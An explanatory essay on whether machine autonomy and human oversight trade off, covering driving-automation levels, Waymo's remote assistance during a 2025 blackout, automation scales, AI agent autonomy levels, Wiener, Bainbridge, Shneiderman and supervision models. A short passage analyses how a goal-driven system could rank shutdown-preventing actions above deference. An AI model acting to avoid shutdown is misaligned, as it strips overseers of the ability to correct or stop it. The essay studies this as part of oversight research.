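# Machine autonomy and human oversight: whether more of one means less of the other

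## What autonomy and oversight mean, and how each is measured

Machine autonomy is the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without a person deciding at the time. Human oversight consists of the arrangements people use to observe a system, judge what it does, and correct or stop it. Engineers have worked on how the two relate since at least the 1970s, in undersea robots and later in aircraft and cars. The same questions now arise for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps by browsing the web, running code or operating other software. Many people assume that more autonomy means less oversight, but they disagree about whether autonomy itself reduces oversight or whether the reduction comes from how organisations design, staff and release their machines.

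Driving automation transfers tasks from the driver to the car in small steps. Ordinary cruise control holds a speed the driver has chosen, so the driver stops working the accelerator but still steers, brakes and watches the road. Adaptive cruise control also slows the car for traffic ahead. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the familiar "levels" of driving automation, places it at Level 1 on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car does this and keeps to the centre of its lane at the same time. The driver's hands and feet may now have little to do, but SAE International (2021) states in its public chart that this person is still driving and must supervise constantly.

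Level 3 covers features that drive the car in a traffic jam. According to the version of the chart in SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), the person may stop supervising but must drive when the feature signals them to. Level 4 includes local driverless taxis, which drive without anyone on board having to take over and may have no pedals or steering wheel. Level 5 cars would do the same everywhere and in all conditions.

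The taxi's passenger does none of the driving and decides little beyond the destination. At the robotaxi company Waymo, some of the human involvement has moved to remote assistants, whose work Waymo (2024) likened to "phone-a-friend". The driving system requests information about a confusing scene and stays in control of the car while it waits. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that these assistants do not continuously monitor vehicles and that the software can use or reject their advice. About 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. A driver using adaptive cruise control is supposed to watch one car all the time, whereas a remote assistant deals with a car only after it sends a request.

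### Autonomy, capability and controllability

Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone permits it to do so unsupervised. Autonomy also depends on that permission. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. On this definition, a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. In their opposite example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can do almost nothing but is highly autonomous, because it runs all day in the background of an application with nobody supervising it.

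*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead defines autonomy as a capacity to act "without external direction or control". Researchers can test a capacity in a laboratory, but if autonomy means what a system has permission to do, they have to look at how an organisation has set it up.

Controllability is the extent to which a person's attempt to correct or stop a system would succeed in time. A system can have either controllability or oversight without the other. For example, a machine may stop reliably when someone presses a button, even though nobody is near the button. Staff may also be watching a machine attentively with no means of stopping it.

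### The parts of oversight

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, defines human oversight as requiring at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The briefing adds four conditions for this to work, taken from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the system must provide a way to override it, and the overseer must have the information to judge its decisions, the authority to reverse them, and intentions that fit the job. Oversight is nominal when the overseer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome.

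SAE's levels of driving automation record the role that a system's design assigns to a person, so they cannot show whether the person is performing it. According to SAE International, a driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control engaged "still has the role of driver".

Oversight can be divided further into five abilities: seeing what the system is doing, understanding it well enough to recognise a mistake, intervening in time, reversing the system's actions, and changing the system afterwards to prevent a repeat of the mistake. More autonomy can reduce one of these abilities without reducing another, and reversal is the clearest example. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the need for human approval as a feature of the autonomy design, and reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on the tool and on how practical it is to undo the action. An agent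 that edits a document with saved versions can work alone all night and leave every change reversible, while a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover even if people approved it.

A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that several of these abilities are separate. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. At about 5 pm, requests began to come in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, though not all of them involved dark signals. During that period, 829 of its cars operated in the area for at least part of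 the time.

Help for individual cars had become slow, but the company could still control the fleet. It suspended its ride service at about 5.55 pm and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot. It could also still change the system afterwards, and it added alerts to warn staff sooner of a surge in requests.

No single number can summarise the five abilities, because they are measured in different units. A researcher can measure the share of faults that people notice, compare the seconds a correction takes with the seconds the situation allows, or estimate the financial cost of undoing an action. Even a simple count involves judgement. California's regulator records a "stoppage event" when a car is stopped for 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that, without expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the help was necessary.

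### Scales of automation

Researchers have measured autonomy for longer than oversight. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and mechanical arms, and set out ten levels of sharing work with a computer. In the version that later researchers usually reproduce, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and one suggestion at level 4. It carries out the suggestion at level 5 if the person approves, and at level 6 unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upward it acts without waiting for the person. It reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and at level 9 only if its program determines that it should. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

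At level 5 a person is *in the loop* and must approve each action, but at level 6 a person is *on the loop* and may intervene while the system acts. An operator who stops paying attention therefore holds up the action at level 5 and lets it through at level 6. Waymo's remote assistants fit neither label for a whole journey. When a car waits for confirmation at a traffic light that is out, an assistant is in the loop for that one decision, but no assistant is following the car for most of the trip.

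Taking control back from the computer was an engineering problem from the start. The operator of one experimental arm at MIT in the same period could interrupt the computer by pulling on a control stick or pressing a stop button. But by then the stick and the arm were often in different positions, so the designers had to build a separate transition to realign them.

A single scale of automation also doesn't show which parts of a job the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation. For example, a hospital program might collect a patient's results and produce a diagnosis with no human help, and a doctor might then choose the treatment unaided. The first two stages would be highly automated and the third would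 be manual.

The *degree of automation* ranks systems by how many stages are automated and how fully. Experiments on operators use it to compare how people cope when the machine fails. It gives only an order, and some systems can't be placed in that order. Full automation of analysis and partial automation of choice, for example, have no common unit, so neither can be ranked above the other.

### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

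Feng and colleagues base their scale on the user's role. To illustrate it, they sketch how an agent would handle a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States at each of five levels. The request and the agent's model and tools stay the same, so only the user's role changes.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What control the user keeps |
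|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps when called on; may suggest actions but does not take them unasked | Plans and directs the whole task |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the plan and take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Can pause it, comment and request changes; may have no way to take over directly |
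| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or an action that needs sign-off | Approves or rejects; supplies passwords and other missing items |
| 5. Observer | Makes every decision itself | Can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

They argue from this that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The sketches are illustrations rather than tests, but they do show that one set of abilities is compatible with very different amounts of user control. They do not show that capability is irrelevant to the choice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an earlier scale, by Morris and colleagues (2023), on which higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI capabilities advance. The two views can be reconciled, because capability limits how much autonomy is useful and developers choose a level at or below that limit.

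*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which classifies the risk of agents that companies build for internal use, adopts the levels and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones. But an agent's level is a poor guide to how much oversight actually takes place. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users at Level 4 will approve whatever they are shown. They also observe that if one simple approval is all that keeps a Level 4 agent from earning money on its own, it is about as risky as a Level 5 agent that needs no approval.

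One proposed way to measure autonomy is an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user involvement. If it reaches a chosen success threshold, it is rated Level 5, the highest level. Otherwise, a person or another AI system gives it the kind of help typical of Level 4, then Level 3, and so on until it passes. The agent's level is set by the help it needed to pass.

The procedure has a weakness as support for the claim, because an agent built to stop and ask for approval will fail the unassisted round, and so will one left to run alone that is not capable enough. Only a record of why the agent needed help can show whether a low level reflects its design or a lack of ability.

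### Three different claims about a conflict

People who say that autonomy and control conflict may mean any of three things, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to the others.

One link between autonomy and oversight is a matter of definition. If autonomy means acting without external direction or control, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel word it, then a more autonomous system is under less control as it acts, and no experiment could show otherwise. But this definition covers only the moment of action, so people may still be able to read the logs, undo the result or retrain the system the next day. For example, the Level 5 agent in the table accepts no input from its user but still has an off-switch.

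A different claim is that machines act faster, and in greater numbers, than people can follow. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic version in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in a passage that the EDPS quotes. Designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. She concluded that the operator cannot do this in real time, and can judge only at some higher level whether the machine's decisions are acceptable. How much this limits oversight depends on factors such as the number of machines per person, the time before harm and the quality of the displays. Waymo's assistants, for example, usually answered promptly but could not do so on one evening in December.

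The remaining claim is about the machine's objectives. Suppose a system ranks its possible actions by how far each one advances a goal. If a shutdown would leave the goal unmet, actions that prevent the shutdown rank higher than actions that allow it, unless the goal gives weight to human correction or the system treats a person's attempt to stop it as evidence of its own error. In those cases the system may show *deference*, meaning it lets a person decide, correct it or shut it down. Extra staff and better displays do not remove the incentive to prevent a shutdown, though they may help people notice its effects. Cruise control has no such incentive because it does not choose actions by their effect on its own off switch.

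### The trade-off frontier

A graph can show autonomy on the horizontal axis and oversight on the vertical axis, where oversight is the chance that people notice a serious error and correct it in time. Every arrangement of machine, tools and staff is a point on this graph. The *trade-off frontier* is the set of points, achievable with present tools and staff, where neither autonomy nor oversight can increase without reducing the other. Many real systems lie inside the frontier. For example, a team with a confusing display and no authority to press the stop button can improve its oversight without reducing autonomy, so its problems are not evidence that the two conflict.

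Removing an approval step from a well-run system moves it along the frontier, giving it more autonomy and less oversight. A new tool or method can shift the frontier itself, so that a system has more of both. After the blackout, Waymo introduced a way to mark a whole region as being without power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. One decision about a district can now replace many confirmations at single junctions, leaving the assistants more time for the remaining requests. This looks like an outward shift, but if assistants used to catch real mistakes in the confirmations that the cars no longer request, part of the gain is only a movement along the old frontier.

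How much oversight a system should have is a separate question from how much is possible. US Senator Edward Markey's office questioned seven driverless-vehicle operators in February 2026 and concluded that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs far stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup. If that is right, the need for oversight rises with autonomy, and if the maximum possible oversight falls as autonomy rises, that need is hardest to meet in the most autonomous systems.

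An *inherent trade-off* is a frontier that slopes downward under any design, whatever tools people invent. Records of progress over time do not settle whether one exists, because the claim is about the frontier's shape. If a fleet's autonomy and oversight have both improved over ten years, either the frontier moved outward or the fleet began well inside it. In both cases, its operators may still have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

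## Arguments over whether the conflict is built in

The definitional argument has two premises: no person decides on an autonomous act at the time, and control consists of people's decisions about what the machine does. It follows that nobody controls such an act as it happens. The argument is valid, and engineers have often built it into their scales of automation. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, the computer's share of the work grows only as the person's share shrinks, so a designer who relies on the scale cannot describe a system with more of both.

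The difficulty is deciding what counts as "control". Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, describe autonomy in AI as the absence of "direct, real-time human intervention", which leaves room for control before and after the AI acts. Autonomy in this sense leads to a general loss of oversight only if these other kinds of control are worth little without live intervention. Two older arguments for thinking so are that correction may come too late and that people who rarely intervene may forget how.

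### Machines that act before anyone can judge them

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, set out the argument about lateness. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His target was a popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put in, and that a machine must therefore always remain open to human interference. He granted that people may be able to understand any machine eventually. His argument was about when:

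1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster than people.
2. People may therefore understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished.
3. To prevent a disaster, people need information early enough to act on it, as well as a means of changing the machine's course.
4. So if a machine's action is fast and irrevocable, people cannot effectively control it once it has started, even if in theory it remains open to their criticism.

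Wiener explained the third premise with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients may have sound muscles and motor nerves but still be unable to stand because they cannot feel where their limbs are. Someone with a working stop button but no timely information is in a similar position: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

The argument can be written as a comparison of times. Let *n* be the time before a person notices a fault, *j* the time needed to judge it, *s* the time a stop command takes to work, and *h* the time until the harm becomes irreversible. Intervention succeeds only if *n* + *j* + *s* < *h*. Suppose an operator notices a fault after 10 seconds, decides in 20 and stops the machine in 5. The same operator can prevent a harm that takes a minute but not one that takes 15 seconds. A faster machine usually shortens *h*, while better displays shorten *n* and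 *j*. If people can undo the result at any time, *h* has no limit and the machine's speed matters much less, so Wiener's argument depends on the action being "irrevocable" as well as "fast".

His own examples give this point mixed support. He reported that learning programs for checkers could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, using tactics that nobody had foreseen. This shows that a machine can act in ways its maker cannot follow. In another example, a factory owner programs a bottle plant for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The plant was slow enough for him to intervene, but he needed a report on unsold stock, which any competent designer could have provided.

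Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the company's checkers program, replied to Wiener in the journal *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, and he insisted that everything that comes out of it was put in by someone. In the longer extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he reasoned that what look like a machine's intentions are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by the programmer's rules. He made an exception only for the occasional malfunction.

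Samuel's argument answers Wiener's remarks about originality but does not address his argument about time. Even if every move of a checkers program follows from rules that Samuel wrote, he may be unable to work out the next move before the program makes it. Samuel did not change his mind in later writing. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981), commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, judged the fears "largely unjustified". But in the same comments he credited the computer with a million-fold advantage in speed over the brain, which is more than Wiener's first premise requires.

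Samuel had a better case against Wiener's argument about obedience. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both clever enough to be useful and obedient, but Wiener held that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He expected the same conflict in machines as they became more capable. The analogy is weak, because slaves had interests of their own that their owners overrode, and Wiener did not show how a machine would come to have any. Samuel's denial that machines have a will is a fair answer to the argument but an incomplete one, because avoiding shutdown could be one of his "subsidiary intentions" even if the machine has no will. Formal models of a machine with an off switch later made this possibility precise.

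### Hard tasks and lost practice

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) makes an argument that, unlike Wiener's, applies even to slow machines. It concerns industrial processes, in which operators were usually left responsible for abnormal conditions. Designers automate the work they know how to specify, so the tasks left to the operator tend to be the hardest. Those tasks take skill, which operators used to maintain by doing the routine work that the automatic system now does. The more reliable the automation is, the longer they go without practice. The irony, for Bainbridge, is that the more advanced the control system is, "the more crucial may be the contribution of the human operator".

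A chemical plant operator may have an hour to deal with a fault, which is plenty of time by Wiener's standard, and still not know what to do because the plant has run automatically for two years. This lost practice lengthens *j* in the comparison of times above, possibly without limit.

Bainbridge's premises, though, describe only one way of organising work. Operators can rehearse emergencies in a simulator while the plant continues to run itself, which costs some money but restores their skills without reducing the plant's autonomy. They can also run the plant by hand on some shifts, which does reduce its autonomy for those hours. Bainbridge herself discussed remedies and the possibility of keeping operators involved in decisions while the process runs.

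There is some reason to doubt the remedies. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) define an irony in Bainbridge's sense as a solution that makes the problem bigger. They extend the idea to human factors engineering, the discipline that fits machines and work to people, whose main methods are training, procedures, design and more automation. An extra alarm might help an operator notice a fault, or it might become one more thing to check during an emergency. Finding out which happens requires experiments on operators.

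Designers can also escape the irony by automating the abnormal conditions, so that nobody needs the lost skill. They did this with lifts, which once had human operators. Redundant safety systems stop the car from falling even if the power fails or a cable breaks. This was possible partly because lift shafts are much alike, and few other workplaces are as predictable.

### Human control and automation on separate axes

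The lift is also a favourite example of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who denies that there is a general conflict. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) blames one-dimensional scales such as Sheridan and Verplank's for making designers believe they had to choose between automation and human control, and he says his own textbook repeated the mistake. On such a scale, more automation always means less human control, whatever the product is like. He plots the two on separate axes instead, and for complex and poorly understood tasks he recommends designs that are high on both.

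Others had criticized the scales before Shneiderman. He quotes "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" (2013), in which Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues reject the belief that autonomy has a single dimension. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger has some self-sufficiency, but its owner can still tell it which room to clean. They also reject the belief that full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to work together. Shneiderman cites a "law" named after the roboticist Robin Murphy as well, which holds that robots in the field fall short of the autonomy their designers intended, and that the people who must deal with the shortfall lack good ways to coordinate with them. If this is right, people often lose control because designers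 assumed nobody would need it.

Shneiderman's examples, such as the lift, show how a product can combine high levels of human control and automation. Passengers press buttons to call the lift and choose a floor. The buttons light up to confirm each choice, and a display shows where the lift is. The machinery moves the car and opens the doors only at a floor, while software coordinates several lifts and positions them according to the time of day and the number of passengers. Firefighters and removal crews have override controls. The passenger therefore controls the destination, the building's staff and the fire service control exceptional use, and the machine controls nearly everything else.

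The user of a phone camera picks the subject, framing and moment, and can set the flash or apply a filter. The camera adjusts the aperture and focus and compensates for a shaking hand, while the screen shows what the picture will look like. If the autofocus settles on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can correct it by touching the person on the screen. After taking the picture, the user can crop it or change the brightness.

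The camera is a good counterexample to the claim that automating a task must reduce the user's control. It does more of the work than a manual camera, and an untrained user is more likely to get the intended picture with it. But in both of Shneiderman's examples, a person sets the goal and the machine only finds the means. A lift is highly automated but has very little autonomy in choosing what to do, because the passenger picks the floor. It is therefore weak evidence about machines with a lot of autonomy.

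Shneiderman later expanded the scheme into a book, which received a favorable review from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body in the field Bainbridge wrote for. HFES's *Book Review* (2022) makes three criticisms: the book is too long, it cites too little recent human-factors research, and some later chapters stray from AI. None concerns the two axes. The reviewer describes Shneiderman's goal as "maximum automation that still enables the highest level of human supervisory control". Read literally, this implies that beyond some point, more automation means less control. The trade-off frontier would be flat at first and slope downward later, and the camera would be an example from the flat part.

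### Conflicting goals and missing time

Shneiderman's hospital example, a pump that gives patients in severe pain a dose of painkiller when they squeeze a trigger, comes closer to a machine that must weigh one goal against another. In the simple version, the patient controls the dosing, but a lock prevents another dose for six to ten minutes and caps the total over a few hours. Shneiderman rates this version high in human control and low in automation. In the version he prefers, the patient still squeezes the trigger, but sensors and machine learning determine the dose, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps. He rates this version high in both.

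However, the patient no longer decides the size of the dose, while the hospital has gained a way to supervise the pumps. Both changes may be good for patients, but a single axis called "human control" combines the patient's loss with the hospital's gain. The patient wants relief and the hospital wants to prevent an overdose, and when these aims conflict, the software resolves the conflict using weights that the patient did not choose. His forecast for cars has the same ambiguity. He rates the self-driving cars of 2020 as high in automation but too low in human control, and thinks those of 2040 could have plenty of both. But he also expects drivers to have less to do while regional centres supervise thousands of cars. If that supervision counts as more human control, it belongs to the centres rather than the drivers.

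Shneiderman gives up the claim when there is no time for feedback. He lists airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and defensive weapons as devices with high automation and low human control, because "there is no time for human intervention or control". For these he relies on careful design, thorough testing and monitoring of the devices in use. Engineers can therefore find a fault across thousands of airbags and correct the next model, but a driver cannot stop an airbag that is about to inflate by mistake. Wiener also considered machines that people cannot interrupt, and advised making sure beforehand that the machine's purpose is the one they really want.

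Speed matters less when people can repair the damage. Shneiderman gives the example of "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes. He writes that market managers with adequate trade logs can often repair the damage afterwards. The traders have no more time to react than the driver does, but *h* is much longer.

Shneiderman acknowledges that difficult questions remain, including the loss of skills that people need when automation fails and how hard it is to stay alert with little to do, so he has not refuted Bainbridge's argument. He also calls for objective measures of control and autonomy. Until these exist, placing a product in the top right corner of his chart is a matter of judgement, and nobody can check whether control stayed high as automation rose.

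### Control without live intervention

Another reply to the conflict is to redefine control. Campaigners and diplomats began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons after the campaign group Article 36 used it in a 2013 report on British weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a theory of it with two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against what it does. *Tracing* requires that somebody involved in its design or use understands what it can do and can properly answer for the outcome. Neither condition requires a person to watch the system or approve its actions.

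In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the theory to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they own, meaning that they are answerable for it. Samuel anticipated part of this in his 1960 reply, which attributed a machine's intentions to the people who had programmed it.

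The airbag shows how much this idea of control differs from Shneiderman's. It tracks its designers' reasons for fitting it if it inflates in serious crashes and stays folded when the car hits a kerb, and its behaviour traces to a person if a competent engineer answers for the design. The two accounts agree about how the airbag works but define control differently, so an airbag that meets both conditions is under meaningful human control on this account and under little human control on Shneiderman's chart.

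So autonomy does not conflict with meaningful human control in this sense, but the concept then covers less of oversight. Courts can use it to decide whom to hold responsible, and engineers can use it as a design standard, but it doesn't help a driver when an airbag inflates by mistake. Applying it also requires somebody to establish whether a system tracks human reasons. That is feasible for an airbag, which only has to inflate or not, but much harder for a machine that makes its own plans in situations its designers never considered.

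Many who use the phrase "meaningful human control" want to restore people's ability to intervene while a system is running. Liu and Xu report that Boardman and Butcher (2019) define it as the ability to make informed choices in time to influence the system. Liu and Xu themselves would allow AI full discretion over low-risk routine work, require human supervision for moderate risks, and leave the final decision to people for surgical robots and autonomous weapons. They also note that the term has no universally accepted definition. Anyone who claims that a highly autonomous weapon is under meaningful human control therefore has to explain whether a person could stop it or would only be held responsible afterwards.

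### Proposals to withhold full autonomy

Several recent papers argue that developers should not build fully autonomous AI. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, base their case on risk. As Adewumi and colleagues summarize it, the risks to people increase with a system's autonomy. This is plausible if all else is equal, because users can no longer catch mistakes in the decisions they give up. But systems also differ greatly in other ways, and some, such as the unsupervised calculator agent that Feng and colleagues described, can do almost no harm. The argument from risk also concerns how much oversight a system needs and doesn't settle how much is possible.

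Adewumi and colleagues use three levels of autonomy from a 1990 model. A system at level 1 achieves objectives that people set, at level 2 it can also adapt to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it can develop its own objectives. They define *fully autonomous* AI as level 3 AI without responsible human oversight, so a fully autonomous system that people responsibly oversee is impossible by definition. The definition doesn't settle whether a level 3 system can have such oversight. They evidently think it can, since they recommend oversight "especially for level 3 autonomous AI". So despite their paper's title, they assume that high autonomy and human oversight are compatible.

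Adewumi and colleagues support the recommendation with twelve arguments, from extinction and biased data to job losses. Some are about the quality of oversight more than its absence, and these raise a problem for the proposal. They cite studies in which students and consumers accepted an AI system's output without checking it, and others in which a language model's written reasoning left out part of what produced its answer. Oversight by people who trust too easily and see misleading explanations may well be oversight in name only. The paper leaves it to developers in each field to decide what responsible oversight consists of, so the hardest part of the problem remains open.

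Another of the twelve relies on a count of AI incidents in the news, compiled by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The count stayed below 100 for just over seven years and rose to more than 600 from February 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. But it covers AI of every kind, and the number of people using AI was also growing, so it cannot show that autonomy caused the rise.

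Adewumi and colleagues also answer the objection that people are a bottleneck and that taking them out of the process would speed up progress. They reply that people without a meaningful part to play would lose their sense of being valued. That loss should be weighed against faster progress, but it does not show that progress would not be faster. Riesen (2022) makes a moral case for fully autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues object that he does not explain whose laws these are or how anyone could verify the reliability. The point about verification is strong, because the people who deploy a weapon that needs no supervisor must do all their checking in advance.

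Hooker and Kim (2019) argue that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical, because they follow Immanuel Kant in taking autonomy to mean acting on rational moral principles. Adewumi and colleagues reply that people are autonomous and often behave badly. But people are not autonomous in Kant's sense when they behave badly, so this reply does not refute the argument. A stronger objection is that Hooker and Kim's conclusion applies only to machines that meet Kant's standard, and a machine can run unsupervised without meeting it.

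### The user's own autonomy

Human autonomy, which is easy to confuse with oversight, is also part of the debate. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls warned in 2019 that the growth of artificial autonomy could undermine human autonomy. Carina Prunkl's *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI* denies that the two conflict by nature. Prunkl divides human autonomy into authenticity, or having beliefs and values that are really one's own, and agency, or being able to act on them. An AI system can damage authenticity by manipulating people or support it by helping them notice their biases. The effect depends on how people design and use the system, and acting alone does not make a system manipulative.

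Prunkl illustrates agency with an example that involves no machine. Sarah is busy, so she asks her friend John to do her shopping and tells him to choose what he likes. John now makes all the decisions about groceries, but Sarah has not given up her autonomy, because she asked him freely and knew what she was asking. Prunkl holds that delegating a task to an AI system is no different. In her view, it also matters little if Sarah comes to depend on the help, as long as the dependence is legitimate, since people already depend on electricity and on one another without losing their autonomy.

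The example works partly because so little is at stake. Sarah will see the groceries when John comes home, she does not have to eat them, and next week she can do her own shopping. If John were investing her pension, she might not discover a bad decision for years. She would still have delegated freely, but she would be much less able to put things right. Sarah can therefore keep her autonomy while having less oversight of John, so Prunkl's conclusion about autonomy does not carry over to oversight.

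Delegation is also different for people who never agreed to it. Prunkl mentions loan applicants, who did not choose the bank's automated system but whose options its decisions can severely narrow. She attributes such harms to how people use AI systems, the context, and the unpredictability of some systems, rather than to autonomous operation as such. This distinction holds if autonomy just means running without supervision. But she notes that engineers sometimes use the word for a system's ability to learn and act on experience. Learning makes a system harder to predict, so autonomy in this sense is partly responsible for the unpredictability that she treats as a separate cause.

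### What argument alone can settle

Conceptual argument can settle the definitional claim. A person cannot approve every action of a machine that acts without approval, and no display or training will change that. Argument can also refute the opposite extreme, that every gain in automation reduces human control, because that claim covers all machines and a single counterexample, such as a phone camera, disproves it.

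Arguments over whether the conflict is built in cannot settle how much oversight people lose in practice when a machine gets more autonomy. That depends on how soon they notice a fault, how well they judge it after months without practice, and how long they have before the harm is permanent. Wiener and Bainbridge were right that these things matter, but their arguments don't include figures for any of them. The same extra autonomy might barely reduce oversight in a well-staffed control room but leave a single tired operator with no chance of stopping an accident.

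## Models of limited attention and delegated authority

Formal models assume values for how long people take to respond and how far a machine's objectives differ from theirs, then work out the consequences. Robotics researchers have modelled how many machines one person can supervise, which depends mainly on attention. Economists have modelled when a manager should let a better-informed employee decide, which depends on how far their aims differ.

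### How many machines one person can supervise

A person in charge of several robots gives one of them instructions, leaves it to work and turns to the next. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define *neglect time* (NT) as the time for which a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. *Interaction time* (IT) is the time the person then needs to bring it back to peak performance. While one robot runs unattended, the supervisor can deal with NT/IT others. The largest number of robots that one person can manage, known as the *fan-out* (FO), is therefore

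FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a robot runs unattended for 10 minutes (its neglect time, NT) and then needs 2 minutes of attention (its interaction time, IT). The supervisor can help five other robots during those 10 minutes, so the fan-out is six. Each robot takes up IT/(NT + IT) of the supervisor's time, which *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) calls "robot attention demand". Here it is 2/12, or about 17%. If better software raises the neglect time to 20 minutes, the fan-out rises to 11 and the attention demand falls to 2/22, or about 9%.

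More autonomy, measured by neglect time, has nearly halved the attention that each robot gets. Whether this reduces oversight depends on how the company uses the time saved. If the supervisor still has six robots, they take up about 55% of the working day, and the supervisor can spend the rest checking robots that have not requested help. If the company adds five more equally autonomous robots, the supervisor no longer has time for these checks.

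Fan-out is an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether the supervisor can attend to all the other robots within each robot's neglect time. A robot that needs help every three minutes can make a team unmanageable if two others each need two minutes of the supervisor's attention, even if those two can then run alone for an hour.

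The neglect time also depends on the threshold. A company that demands a higher standard has to send the supervisor back sooner, so the same robot might have a fan-out of 11 by a lenient standard and 6 by a strict one. A badly chosen performance measure can hide errors. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that approaches its target quickly while heading into a dead end. They also point out that designers can raise the neglect time simply by slowing the robot down, since it then takes longer to get into trouble.

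Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. In one experiment, eight people competed for cash prizes over eight races, each with 18 robots and 10 targets. On average, they kept 1.5 robots active at once when using the simplest type, which stopped at any obstacle. The average was 2.9 for robots that could bounce off obstacles and 5.1 for robots that planned a route around whatever they could sense. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1.

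Higher speed had the opposite effect. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times as fast, the average number of active robots fell from 4.4 to 1.6. This fits Wiener's argument that fast machines leave people less time, although here the result was that robots sat idle. The experiments measured how many machines people could keep busy. They did not measure how many errors people could catch, because the simulated robots never crashed.

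### When the formula gives too high a number

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user. They put a robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed how long it made progress. The results were consistently too high. Videos showed that users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end. Users also set shorter goals because they did not trust the robots to solve small problems.

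Overestimating the neglect time can overload a supervisor. If a company believes that it is 20 minutes when it is really 10, it will give one supervisor 11 robots. Each needs 17% of the supervisor's time, so together they need about 183%.

The formula also works only if no two robots need help at the same time. If three need help at once, the third waits four minutes while the supervisor spends two minutes on each of the others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average delay. In the table, the average interaction time is still 2 minutes, but running times and interaction times both vary randomly, following the exponential distribution that is standard in simple queueing models.

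| Average neglect time | Robots | Supervisors | Share of time each supervisor is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 | 1 | 81% | 2.8 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 6 | 1 | 52% | 1.3 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 11 | 1 | 84% | 4.3 minutes |
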